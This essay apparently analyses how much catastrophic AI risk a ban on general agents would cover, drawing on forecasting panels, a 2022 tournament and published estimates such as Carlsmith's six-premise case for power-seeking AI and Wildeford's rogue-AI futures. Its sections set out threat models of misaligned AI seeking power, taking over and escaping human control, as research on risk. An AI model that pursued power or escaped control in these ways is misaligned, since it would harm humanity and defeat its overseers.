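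For the worst kinds of misuse, several experts instead held developers of specialised systems primarily responsible. The expert who worried about biology models did so because those models could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build as they advance, and only their developers are in a position to do the relevant safety research. Another did so for any specialised system that enables cyber operations, robotics, or biological and chemical tools. These few opinions don't measure how much of the risk comes from specialised systems, but they concern catastrophes that a ban on general agents might not prevent.

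Model developers may not be the right ones to address concentrated power. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that guardrails on AI models may do little about market concentration or the replacement of human labour, which may also call for competition policy and labour protections. That doesn't settle how much of the power would have built up without general agents, which is a question about misuse and structural risk more than about who should act.

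### Are the specialists too worried?

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their panel. The experts know AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasting, and earlier research found that such experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Some panelists volunteered through a public form. Of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey, and they may have been more worried than those who didn't. Nearly four fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America.

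Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but those are for catastrophes that kill some 800 million people. The gap between them and the specialists' 17% or 21% is therefore not enough to show that the specialists are exaggerating.

Exaggeration would change misalignment's naive share of 23% only if some groups exaggerated more than others, which they may well have. Each group rated its own subject, and people who chose to work on misalignment may exaggerate its risk more than people who chose to study power or weapons exaggerate theirs. The share would fall to 13% if only the misalignment figure were twice as high as it should be, and rise to 38% if only the other three figures were.

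## What do forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress imply?

Saeri and colleagues asked specialists to rate the causes of catastrophe one at a time, but did not ask how much danger would remain if general agents did not exist. Conditional forecasts come closer to answering that question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of estimating how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash, whereas an ordinary forecast would estimate whether the Democrats will win.

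If forecasters estimated catastrophic risk from AI both with and without general agents, we could subtract one estimate from the other to find how much of the risk a narrow-only regime would cover, as in epidemiology, without sorting the risk by cause. No large panel seems to have forecast the risk in a world that bans general agents, but in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, collected risk forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress.

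*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) uses the same kind of scenarios and gives another reason for them. Two people may disagree about the future because they expect AI to improve at different speeds, or because they expect different effects from equally capable AI. Forecasts for a fixed level of capability separate these two sources of disagreement. In that study, most of the disagreement about the long-run economy was about the effects of equally capable AI.

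### The panel and its two worlds

The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answers a new set of questions about once a month. Its 339 experts are much-cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Each of the four groups gets a quarter of the weight in the results. People affiliated with effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, account for about 15% of the weight, so worried volunteers should distort this panel less than they may have distorted Saeri and colleagues'. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

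The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. A global catastrophe meant that more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period were dead by its end. A catastrophe counted as AI-related only if AI was the direct cause, which probably excludes much structural risk.

The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. Murphy and colleagues write that it can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and can plan and book a family holiday from a few prompts, but rarely solves hard problems in a new way. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Autonomous AI researchers finish years of work in months or days, and agents run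 a publishing company as well as a highly competent chief executive would.

A capability counts as achieved once some AI system can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a professional, even if regulation or habit keeps people from using the system. A ban on building general agents would therefore rule out the rapid-progress world, but a ban only on using them would not.

### From two probabilities to a share

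The median expert gave these probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe:

| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference, as a share of the rapid-world risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 92% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 80% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 80% |

For 2100, the difference is 8 points out of 10, or 80%. The epidemiologists' formula (R − 1)/R gives the same results, where R is the factor by which rapid progress multiplies the risk: 12.5 up to 2030 and 5 over the two longer periods. If the slow world were a world without general agents, a narrow-only regime would cover about four fifths of the risk.

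Those percentages apply only if rapid progress is certain. Coverage is a share of the total risk, which must also account for the chance of slow or moderate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the panel's probabilities without any scenario attached were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Subtracting the slow-progress figures from these totals and dividing by the totals gives 73%, 50% and 60%. By 2050, for example, half of the 2% risk would remain even if everyone knew that progress would be slow.

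So the same panel supports a figure of 80% or one of 50% for 2050, depending on how likely one thinks rapid progress is.

### How the slow world differs from a ban

The slow world still has general assistants that can book holidays, fill an online grocery basket and complete a day's programming. Such an assistant is at least close to a general agent, so the ban may also cover some of the slow-world risk. If half of the 2% risk by 2100 depended on these assistants, the ban would leave only 1 of the rapid world's 10 percentage points uncovered, which is 90% coverage.

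The slow scenario also only requires progress to be slow until 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, in the eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If it does arrive, the median expert expects it around 2050. A world in which AI is still a modest assistant in 2030 could easily have far more capable agents by 2060, so part of that world's 2% risk may come from general agents that arrive late. This may be why the gap between the slow and rapid worlds narrows from a factor of 12.5 to 5 over the longer periods.

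Accounting for progress in narrow AI, by contrast, lowers the estimate. In the slow scenario, all AI progresses slowly, including driverless cars and factory robots, whereas a narrow-only regime would let developers improve protein-design software or military drones as fast as they could. Some of the extra 8 percentage points of risk in the rapid scenario may therefore come from better narrow systems. If those systems raised the risk in a world without general agents from 2% to 4%, coverage in the rapid scenario would fall from 80% to 60%.

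The slow scenario also involves no ban, although the experts could allow for ordinary regulation in both scenarios. They gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity could die. The figures therefore describe the risk remaining after whatever regulation each expert thought likely, and that regulation may differ between the two scenarios.

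An expert told to assume rapid progress might also infer that governments chose not to intervene, or that competition between companies was fierce, and raise the probability of catastrophe for those reasons. The conditional forecast would then reflect those conditions, but banning general agents would not change all of them.

Finally, the calculation divides one median by another, which can give a different result from calculating each forecaster's difference and taking the median. Suppose that one forecaster gives 2% in both worlds, a second gives 1% in the slow world and 10% in the rapid one, and a third gives 8% and 12%. The medians are 2% and 10%, as in the panel, so the slow-world median is again 80% lower. But the forecasters' own estimates are 0%, 90% and 33% lower in the slow world, a median of only 33%. The panel's real answers may not look like this, and checking would require calculating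 the difference for each expert.

### AI's share of all catastrophic risk

The Institute did calculate a ratio for each expert on a related question, how much of the total risk of global catastrophe comes from AI. The median expert attributed about 67% of this century's risk to AI if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median probabilities were 10% for an AI-related catastrophe and 15% for a catastrophe from any cause, so dividing the medians happens to give the same 67% in this case.

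These are shares of the total risk of global catastrophe, which includes natural pandemics and nuclear wars unrelated to AI. With rapid progress, causes other than AI contribute 5 of the 15 percentage points. With slow progress, if AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7% and other causes contribute about 4.7%. In the experts' forecasts, the risk from other causes is therefore nearly the same in both worlds, and AI accounts for almost all of the difference. Moving from rapid to slow progress would cut the total risk by about 55%, though this estimate again combines medians.

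Experts who attributed a large share of catastrophic risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Those who gave it a small share considered the other dangers substantial by themselves. The first argument applies to narrow AI as well as general agents, because software that picks targets for missiles also involves AI in war and can be entirely narrow.

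The Institute has since asked language models similar questions. In September 2026, the median forecast of four leading models for an AI-related catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, well above the human experts' overall figures. The models' median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause was 8.5% by 2050 and 19% by 2100, so the AI-related median was 71% of the any-cause median for 2050 and 65% for 2100.

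The Forecasting Research Institute also asked each model to forecast the risk of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 if the best AI system in March 2027 scored at the 75th percentile of the model's own forecast for a capabilities index. This condition raised the forecast risk by a factor of 1.42. By the (R − 1)/R formula, about 30% of the risk in that more capable world comes from the extra capability. This share is understandably far below 92%, because the comparison is between expected progress and somewhat faster progress over six months. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the tasks that AI forecasters have not yet shown they do well, so the factor deserves less trust than their record on ordinary questions would suggest.

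### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters and AI experts used to disagree about AI's dangers far more than the panel's two groups now disagree about most questions. From June to October 2022, the Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their answers. The organisers rewarded persuasive reasoning. For forecasts that nobody can check for decades, they also rewarded people for predicting the other forecasters' answers.

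A summary that the Institute wrote with Rose Hadshar gives these medians for AI, with the same threshold of 10% of humanity for a catastrophe and a surviving population below 5,000 for extinction:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

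The experts' figures are six to eight times as high over the longer periods and 35 times as high for 2030. Most of this gap remained after months of argument, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later attempt to find its causes with 22 participants. The tournament experts' figure of 12% by 2100 came from only about 30 AI specialists, while the current panel's 5% came from a much broader group, so the drop doesn't mean that experts have become less worried.

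After the tournament, many participants also answered a conditional question that is more relevant to a ban than the slow-progress scenario. It asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence would arise by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. Under this assumption, the superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

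To turn these into a coverage estimate, one also needs the probability of the assumption. If the superforecasters gave such AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2070, it accounts for 0.1 of their 0.225 points, and the risk without it works out at 0.14%. Coverage is then 38%. If they gave it a 20% chance, the risk without it is only 0.03%, and coverage is 86%. At 22.5%, nothing is left over and coverage is 100%. A modest change in how likely people think the technology is can thus move the result from about a third to everything. (The comparison is slightly loose, since the later question was about extinction in general and the earlier one about extinction from AI.)

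The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had considered 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other tests of AI, the experts had given the actual outcome an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters.

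The experts were right about AI progress, but across all the resolved questions, including those about energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. The correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. These results therefore give little reason to prefer either the experts' estimate of 12% or the superforecasters' 2.13%.

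Newer evidence also suggests that AI has progressed faster than most people predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while AI experts were closer but still too low. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly.

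This affects the choice between 50% and 80%. In the panel's first wave, in 2025, the experts predicted on average that 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 and 28% the slow one. These figures are not quite probabilities of the scenarios themselves. If people have kept underestimating AI, the rapid scenario deserves more weight. An expert who became sure of rapid progress would raise their forecast of the risk by 2050 from 2% to 5% without changing either conditional forecast, and the share of that risk that disappears in the slow scenario would rise from 50% to 80%.

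### How the threshold of harm changes the share

All of these estimates concern disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity. The panel also forecast a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths, as a single airliner crash could, or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if it happens, there is an even chance it happens by 2035.

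The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI causes in critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted weapons came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Narrow AI could cause several of these. A program that only balances a power grid can black out a region, a drone's vision system can misclassify a crowd as a target, and a fleet of driverless lorries can share one fatal fault. Cyberattacks are harder to classify as narrow or general, since a specialised tool can find weaknesses in software, but a general agent can plan and carry out the whole attack.

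Large catastrophes would hardly affect coverage at this lower threshold, even if all of them needed general agents. The experts' overall probability of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 is 2%, so at most 2 of the 62 points involve one. If general agents account for 80% of those 2 points and 30% of the other 60, coverage is (1.6 + 18)/62, or 32%. This result depends almost entirely on the 30%, which is invented. If it were 60%, coverage would be 61%.

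Common events also reduce coverage because narrow AI would often cause one even without general agents. Suppose that narrow AI alone has a 38% chance of causing a 50-death event by 2050, and general agents independently have the same chance. The probability of at least one such event is then 62%. Without general agents it is still 38%, so coverage is a little under 40%, although the two kinds of AI are equally dangerous. With chances of 1% each, coverage would be almost exactly 50%, because the two would rarely both cause an event.

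The panel's forecasts for cybercrime fit the same pattern. The median expert expects losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. The slow-progress figure is 34% lower, compared with 92% lower for global catastrophes by 2030. Much of the $70 billion would be lost even without AI, since losses were already nearly $21 billion in 2025. Counting only the growth since then, the slow-progress figure is still just 49% lower.

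Between these extremes, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* covers human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. Extinction is a higher threshold than any of these. The 2022 superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). In their forecasts, AI accounted for 24% of the total risk from all causes of killing a tenth of humanity, and 38% of the total risk of extinction.

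That change is in AI's share of all risk. The superforecasters did not divide the AI part between narrow and general systems, but some of their arguments suggest how it would divide. Sceptics in the tournament pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, that killing them would take enormous resources, and that humans would defend themselves. A faulty grid controller or a drone that misread its target would not overcome these obstacles. A narrow tool might still help somebody make a pathogen that spreads everywhere by itself. Otherwise, it is hard to see how AI could kill the survivors without a general agent's ability to plan, adapt and keep going against resistance.

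A threshold based on deaths also misses some lasting harms. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. This could happen without killing anyone, so neither the 5% nor the 62% would include it. Narrow surveillance tools can help keep a dictatorship in place, so adding permanent dictatorship to the definition of catastrophe could lower coverage, even though the definition would be stricter about whether humanity can recover.

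## How do published individual estimates divide?

An individual's estimate avoids the problem with panel medians because one person chose all the numbers. But most people who publish an estimate cover only one source of risk, usually misalignment. Their figures indicate the risk from general agents, but not its share of total AI risk. A few people, including Paul Christiano in 2023, have divided their estimate of total AI risk.

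### Carlsmith's estimate for power-seeking AI

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates how likely it is that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, split the question into six premises. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
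| It becomes possible and affordable to build the dangerous kind of system | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
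| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives 5.1%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the total to more than 10%, but left the six figures unchanged.

The dangerous kind of system has three properties. It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives. It understands the world well enough to work out what it would gain from power over people. AlphaGo plans its moves in the board game Go but models only the board, so it lacks the third property. Carlsmith thinks driverless cars lack it too.

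These systems are not quite the same as general agents, since a system could qualify by being superb at hacking and mediocre at most other work. But anything that understands what power over people would bring must know a great deal about the world, so nearly all such systems would be general agents or close to it. Carlsmith also counts many small systems working together as one, much as a sensible ban would.

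He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. One of his examples is a system that lacks some of the three properties and seeks power anyway. Even if he added two points and all of that risk came from narrow AI, 72% of the misalignment risk (5.1 of 7.1 points) would still come from the systems he describes. The share should be much higher, because his other examples involve the same systems, built out of scientific curiosity or deployed by mistake.

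Carlsmith's report doesn't estimate the total risk of AI catastrophe, because it leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people and those caused by misaligned systems that don't seek power. If those and all other AI risks added 5 percentage points, power-seeking misalignment would make up about 50% of the total under his first estimate of about 5%, and 67% under an estimate of 10%. The 5 points are hypothetical, and Carlsmith gives no figure for these other risks.

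A commenter on the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a narrow definition of misalignment lowers the estimate by moving some of the risk into other categories. The commenter also noted that people differ in their general optimism, which affects absolute estimates more than relative ones.

Carlsmith doesn't put much trust in the 5%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate also moves between 1% and 10% with his mood. He worried that a long chain of premises lowers the result, since people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. A version with three premises came to 65% × 35% × 20%, or 4.6%, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

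Another step-by-step estimate has changed even more. In June 2025 a forum writer published *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's why*, and later published *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*. P(doom) is a popular name for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. Both figures are about superintelligent AI going wrong. If other AI risks stayed at 5 percentage points, the revision would raise superintelligence's share of the total risk from 36% to 78%.

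### Ord's one in ten

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) does give a total, but it covers existential catastrophe from any cause, not only AI. Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe over the next century at one in six, or about 17%. Unaligned AI accounted for about 10 of those 17 percentage points, and engineered pandemics for about 3. Most of the rest came from other human activities, including unforeseen dangers.

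Unaligned AI accounts for about 60% of all existential risk in Ord's estimates (10/17). Its share of AI risk depends on how much of the risk from other causes also involves AI. If a group used AI to design a pathogen, for example, the catastrophe would fall under engineered pandemics, and Ord's figures don't show how many of the 3 percentage points for that category involve AI. If none do, and AI plays no part in the other causes either, unaligned AI is 100% of the AI risk. Its share is 87% (10/11.5) if half of the pandemic risk involves AI, and 77% (10/13) if all of it does. Some of the unforeseen dangers might also involve AI, which would lower the share further.

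### Wildeford's list of futures

In 2023 the forecaster Peter Wildeford published a very tentative list of what the world might look like at the end of 2100. The entries don't overlap, and they add up to 100%:

| State of the world in 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Broadly like today, with ordinary change and no existential disaster | 73% |
| A rogue AI controls the world | 9% |
| Good for humans, but with some other moral disaster, such as widespread abuse of digital minds | 6% |
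| Aligned AI and a really great future | 5% |
| A dictatorship controls the world, after somebody deliberately misused AI | 4% |
| Humans are extinct because of something else, such as another AI scenario, nuclear war or disease | 2% |
| Humans are extinct because of a rogue AI | 1% |

Rogue AI accounts for 10 points and the dictatorship for 4. If only these count as AI catastrophes, misalignment's share is 71%. Adding the 2 points of other extinctions reduces it to 63%, and adding the moral disasters as well reduces it to 45%. Whether to include the moral disasters is partly an ethical question. Wildeford's examples include factory farming, which people already practise without advanced AI, and a reader who cares only about humans would leave out the whole category.

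The ban covers the 10 points for an AI that runs the world, because such an AI is a general agent. It may also cover the other 4 points, which are for a global dictatorship. A dictator who ruled the whole world would probably need general agents to replace officials and soldiers who might refuse orders, though narrow surveillance tools might be enough. The ban therefore covers between 71% and 100% of the 14 points.

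Wildeford's list runs against the expectation that misalignment accounts for a larger share of risk when the threshold of harm is higher. Humans are still alive in nine tenths of the list's rogue-AI futures. If only extinction counts, rogue AI has 1 point and everything else has 2. Rogue AI's share of AI extinction risk could then be anything from a third to 100%, depending on how much of the "something else" involves AI. One objection in the discussion was that being ruled by a rogue AI is an existential catastrophe whether or not anyone survives, which is correct under the definition used here.

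### Catastrophes without loss of control

Carlsmith's report prompted a team of writers to ask what it left out. In an essay for Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, they argued that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe about as easily while people still controlled it. They assumed that somebody develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, and put the chance of a resulting catastrophe at 26%. They then divided the 26 points by whether people lose control of the AI and whether humanity can recover:

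| | People lose control of AI | People keep control of AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity can't recover | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Humanity can recover | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

(Some sums are off by a tenth of a point because of rounding.)

The 5.7% covers lasting AI takeovers and similar disasters, and the 3.3% covers losses of control from which humanity recovers. The 6.0% includes cases such as a group using an obedient AGI to design a pathogen that ends civilisation. The 10.9%, the largest cell, covers catastrophes of the same kind that do less permanent damage.

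Loss of control makes up 35% of all catastrophes (9.1/26), but 49% of existential ones (5.7/11.7). In these figures, unlike Wildeford's, a stricter threshold raises the share. Assuming that AGI arrives doesn't affect the share, because if AGI had only a 65% chance of arriving by 2070, every cell would shrink by the same proportion.

The team took the 26% from forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, which they adjusted using a model of when AGI might arrive. To divide it, they built a tree from four variables: how fierce the competition to build AI is, how fast AI improves once it reaches a human level, whether one system or several dominate, and whether the AI is aligned. For each of the sixteen combinations, they guessed how often a catastrophe would come from loss of control and how often humanity would recover.

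Multiplying out the branches shows that the AI is misaligned in about 64% of the team's catastrophic worlds, but loss of control causes only 35% of the catastrophes. The team evidently thought that a world with misaligned AGI could have a catastrophe for another reason, such as a war. "Misalignment's share" could therefore mean 64%, the share of catastrophic worlds that contain misaligned systems, or 35%, the share of catastrophes that those systems cause. The second meaning fits the rule of sorting by the last step before the harm.

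The 6.0% depends heavily on whether humanity could rebuild. The team thought that losing 95% of the population would end industrial civilisation for good, because earlier generations have used up the easily reached fossil fuels. Someone who expects the survivors to recover would move part of the 6.0% down a row. If half of it moved, loss of control would make up 66% of the existential risk (5.7/8.7) instead of 49%.

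Readers of the essay also disagreed with the column for risks where control is kept. One argued that ordinary pandemic defences should also work against a pathogen designed with AI, which would make the column smaller. The same reader noted that the essay ignored cyberattacks, and including them would make it larger. The team replied that AI might produce highly novel strains, but conceded that they should have interviewed a few researchers and relied less on published literature.

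Every cell assumes AGI, so when the risk is sorted by technology, a ban on general agents would cover all 26 points, including the 16.9 in which the AI does as people ask. This holds as long as the AGI is an agent rather than a system that only answers questions.

It also treats AGI as necessary for every catastrophe in the table, but the team's own evidence suggests otherwise. They cite estimates of a 0.38% yearly chance of a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia, and an 11% chance that such an exchange would cause a severe nuclear winter. Together these give about a 2% chance of a severe nuclear winter by 2070 without AGI. If 2 of the 26 points came from risks that don't require AGI, coverage would be 92%. They also suspect that AlphaFold and similar advances in protein science could make engineered pandemics more likely, and AlphaFold would stay legal under a narrow-only regime.

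### Scott Alexander's two steps

The blogger Scott Alexander divides the risk less finely in *My AI Opinions* (2026). His estimate starts from a point of no return, after which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems to pass this point will want to do so. If they don't eliminate humanity, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential. The systems could be partly misaligned or serve a regime with abhorrent values, or a bioweapon or nuclear war could strike on the way to superintelligence.

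The 30% applies only to the remaining 80% of cases, so it adds 24 points, for a total of 44%. Alexander gives his p(doom) as 20%, which includes only the first step. Most of the gap between that 20% and Christiano's 46% comes from what each of them counted, so it doesn't show that Alexander is far less worried.

Misalignment's share is at least 45% (20/44). Alexander doesn't divide the other 24 points, but if a third of them came from partly misaligned systems, the share would be 64%. He thinks a coup by an AI company would be hard because too many employees would have to join in, and he finds a government coup scarier. He also suspects that things would be tolerable under most dictators, since a ruler with total security and unlimited wealth has little reason to be cruel. A reader who disagrees would increase the 24 points, which would lower misalignment's share.

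Alexander also guesses that pausing AI for thirty years would carry a 5% risk of destruction by bioweapons, 5% by nuclear weapons and 5% by a slow social collapse. This is the closest any of these estimates comes to describing a world without advanced agents. Most of those 15 points aren't AI risk, but if narrow biology tools were behind every bioweapon catastrophe, the AI risk left during a pause would be 5 points against the original 44, a coverage of 89%. The comparison is rough because Alexander's pause is really a slowdown that would leave existing agents in use, and because his 44% has no fixed end date, though he thinks the point of no return will most likely come around 2040.

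### A tree for building an estimate

Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues built a website on which people can divide their own estimates, as a project at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme. They explain it in *We made a map of the doom debate*. A user picks a danger, such as an existential catastrophe, and a period, such as thirty years. The site then splits the future into two sets of worlds, A and not-A, and combines them by the ordinary rule of probability:

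P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(catastrophe | A) + P(not-A) × P(catastrophe | not-A)

The first split is between worlds where AI makes the catastrophe more likely and worlds where it doesn't. The AI worlds split again by whether most of the danger comes from a single AI or from several. The single-AI worlds split by whether the AI has an internal model of the danger it is causing. If it has such a model, the next split is whether it expects the danger to happen.

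The project's example of a dangerous AI without such a model is a simple missile detection system that a nuclear power has trusted to retaliate. To follow this branch, suppose a user gives a 60% chance that AI makes catastrophe more likely. In half of those worlds a single AI is the main danger, and in a tenth of the single-AI worlds that AI has no model of what it is doing. Such worlds then have a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 3%. If 5% of them end in catastrophe, the branch contributes 0.15 points. With equally invented values elsewhere, the whole tree might look like this:

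| Kind of world | Probability of the world | Chance of catastrophe in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't add to the danger | 40% | 2% | 0.8 points |
| Danger from several AIs | 30% | 15% | 4.5 points |
| One AI, no internal model | 3% | 5% | 0.15 points |
| One AI with a model, doesn't expect the danger | 5.4% | 10% | 0.54 points |
| One AI with a model, expects the danger | 21.6% | 20% | 4.32 points |

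The AI worlds contribute 9.51 points. An AI that understands existential catastrophe is almost certainly general, so a ban on general agents would cover at least the last two rows, or 51% of the total. The missile system is narrow, so the ban would miss it. The ban might or might not cover the 4.5 points from several AIs, because that branch includes both scheming general agents and states that panic about each other's weapons. If all of that branch needed general agents, coverage would be 98%. Measuring coverage would require splitting the branch between general and narrow systems.

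Building the tree led the team to think it significantly more likely that a powerful and otherwise aligned AI would make a terrible mistake, a possibility they had hardly considered before. A ban on general agents would cover such a mistake, even though it isn't misalignment.

Commenters mostly disputed the choice of questions. One thought it irrelevant whether a superintelligence has a model of existential catastrophe, and wanted questions about how fast AI will improve, whether today's alignment methods will keep working and whether governments will take extinction seriously. Another cared most about the difficulty of alignment and the prospects of a treaty banning dangerous AI. The project replied that "AI" also covers older programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, so the tree has to separate systems that know what they are doing from those that don't. A commenter who considered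 misaligned superintelligence a much more likely danger wanted specialised AI in its own category, which would be a more useful split for judging a narrow-only regime.

A member of the project went further in *Are we locked into P(doom)?*, arguing that such trees give too much weight to the AI and too little to the world around it. On this view, any kind of AI is dangerous when it makes conditions worse faster than people can correct them. The post counts recommendation algorithms and trading bots as already harmful. Someone who accepts this view would assign more risk to narrow AI than the other estimates do. But the post gives no probabilities, and the slow erosion it describes is far from an existential catastrophe unless people lose the ability to reverse it.

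The site also offers ready-made trees for well-known people. An AI generated these from their public statements, and those people haven't endorsed them, so the trees aren't evidence of how anyone divides the risk.

### Headline figures

The best-known numbers are also the hardest to divide. In September 2026, after researchers at Anthropic had warned publicly that AI might kill everyone, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected several:

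- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome.
- Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, has given 10% to 20%.
- Elon Musk has given about 20%.
- Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has given 99.99%.
- Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, gives no number but considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

The same month, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

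None of these figures is broken down by source of risk. Axios notes that some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Amodei's "catastrophic outcome" could include a bioweapon attack or a dictatorship. Hubinger's figure has a clearer threshold and a date, but extinction could result from misuse as well as misalignment. Even when a speaker often talks about takeover, their number isn't necessarily an estimate of takeover risk.

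Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates these probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Dividing an estimate by source of risk doesn't make it more accurate, but it does show which risks the person had in mind, which a headline figure leaves out.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus explains in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* that he had considered extinction very unlikely, partly because he doubted that AI would turn malicious any time soon. He raised his estimate because of people's combination of power, recklessness, incompetence and indifference. A rise like this could lower misalignment's share of the risk even as the total goes up, and a single number would not show that change.

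*Varieties of Doom*, an essay from November 2025, argues that p(doom) lumps together seven different outcomes. Its author puts the total at 12%, but gives less than 1% to the classic scenario in which an AI turns everything into something worthless, such as paperclips. That scenario is therefore less than a twelfth of the total, but it isn't all of the misalignment risk, because the author separately considers a war that humans lose to a new species of intelligent machines.

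A narrow-only regime would have more trouble with the scenario the author considers most likely, in which cheap autonomous weapons kill people in long wars, machines become better value than workers, and governments stop caring that birth rates are falling. None of this needs superhuman intelligence, and the author expects it to happen even under a treaty that bans superintelligence. A narrow-only regime would also forbid general agents at or below the human level, but it would still permit drones and factory robots. How much of this scenario it covers therefore depends on whether narrow machines could replace most human labour.

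### The divided estimates side by side

The estimates that divide the total risk by cause attribute between about a third and 71% of it to misalignment or loss of control. When the risk is divided by technology instead, most of these estimates allow for a narrow-only regime covering up to 100% of it, largely because Alexander and the contest team, like Christiano, began by assuming very capable AI. None of them estimated the risk that narrow AI would pose if nobody built general agents, so their totals omit it. If that risk were 2 percentage points, a narrow-only regime would cover 85% of the contest team's existential risk (11.7/13.7).

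| Estimate | What it counts | Share from misalignment or loss of control | Share that may need general agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Irreversible damage within ten years of powerful AI | 48% | Up to 100% |
| Wildeford, 2023 | Rogue AI and AI-enabled dictatorship by 2100 | 71% | 71% to 100% |
| Wildeford, 2023 | The same, plus other extinctions and moral disasters | 45% | At least 45% |
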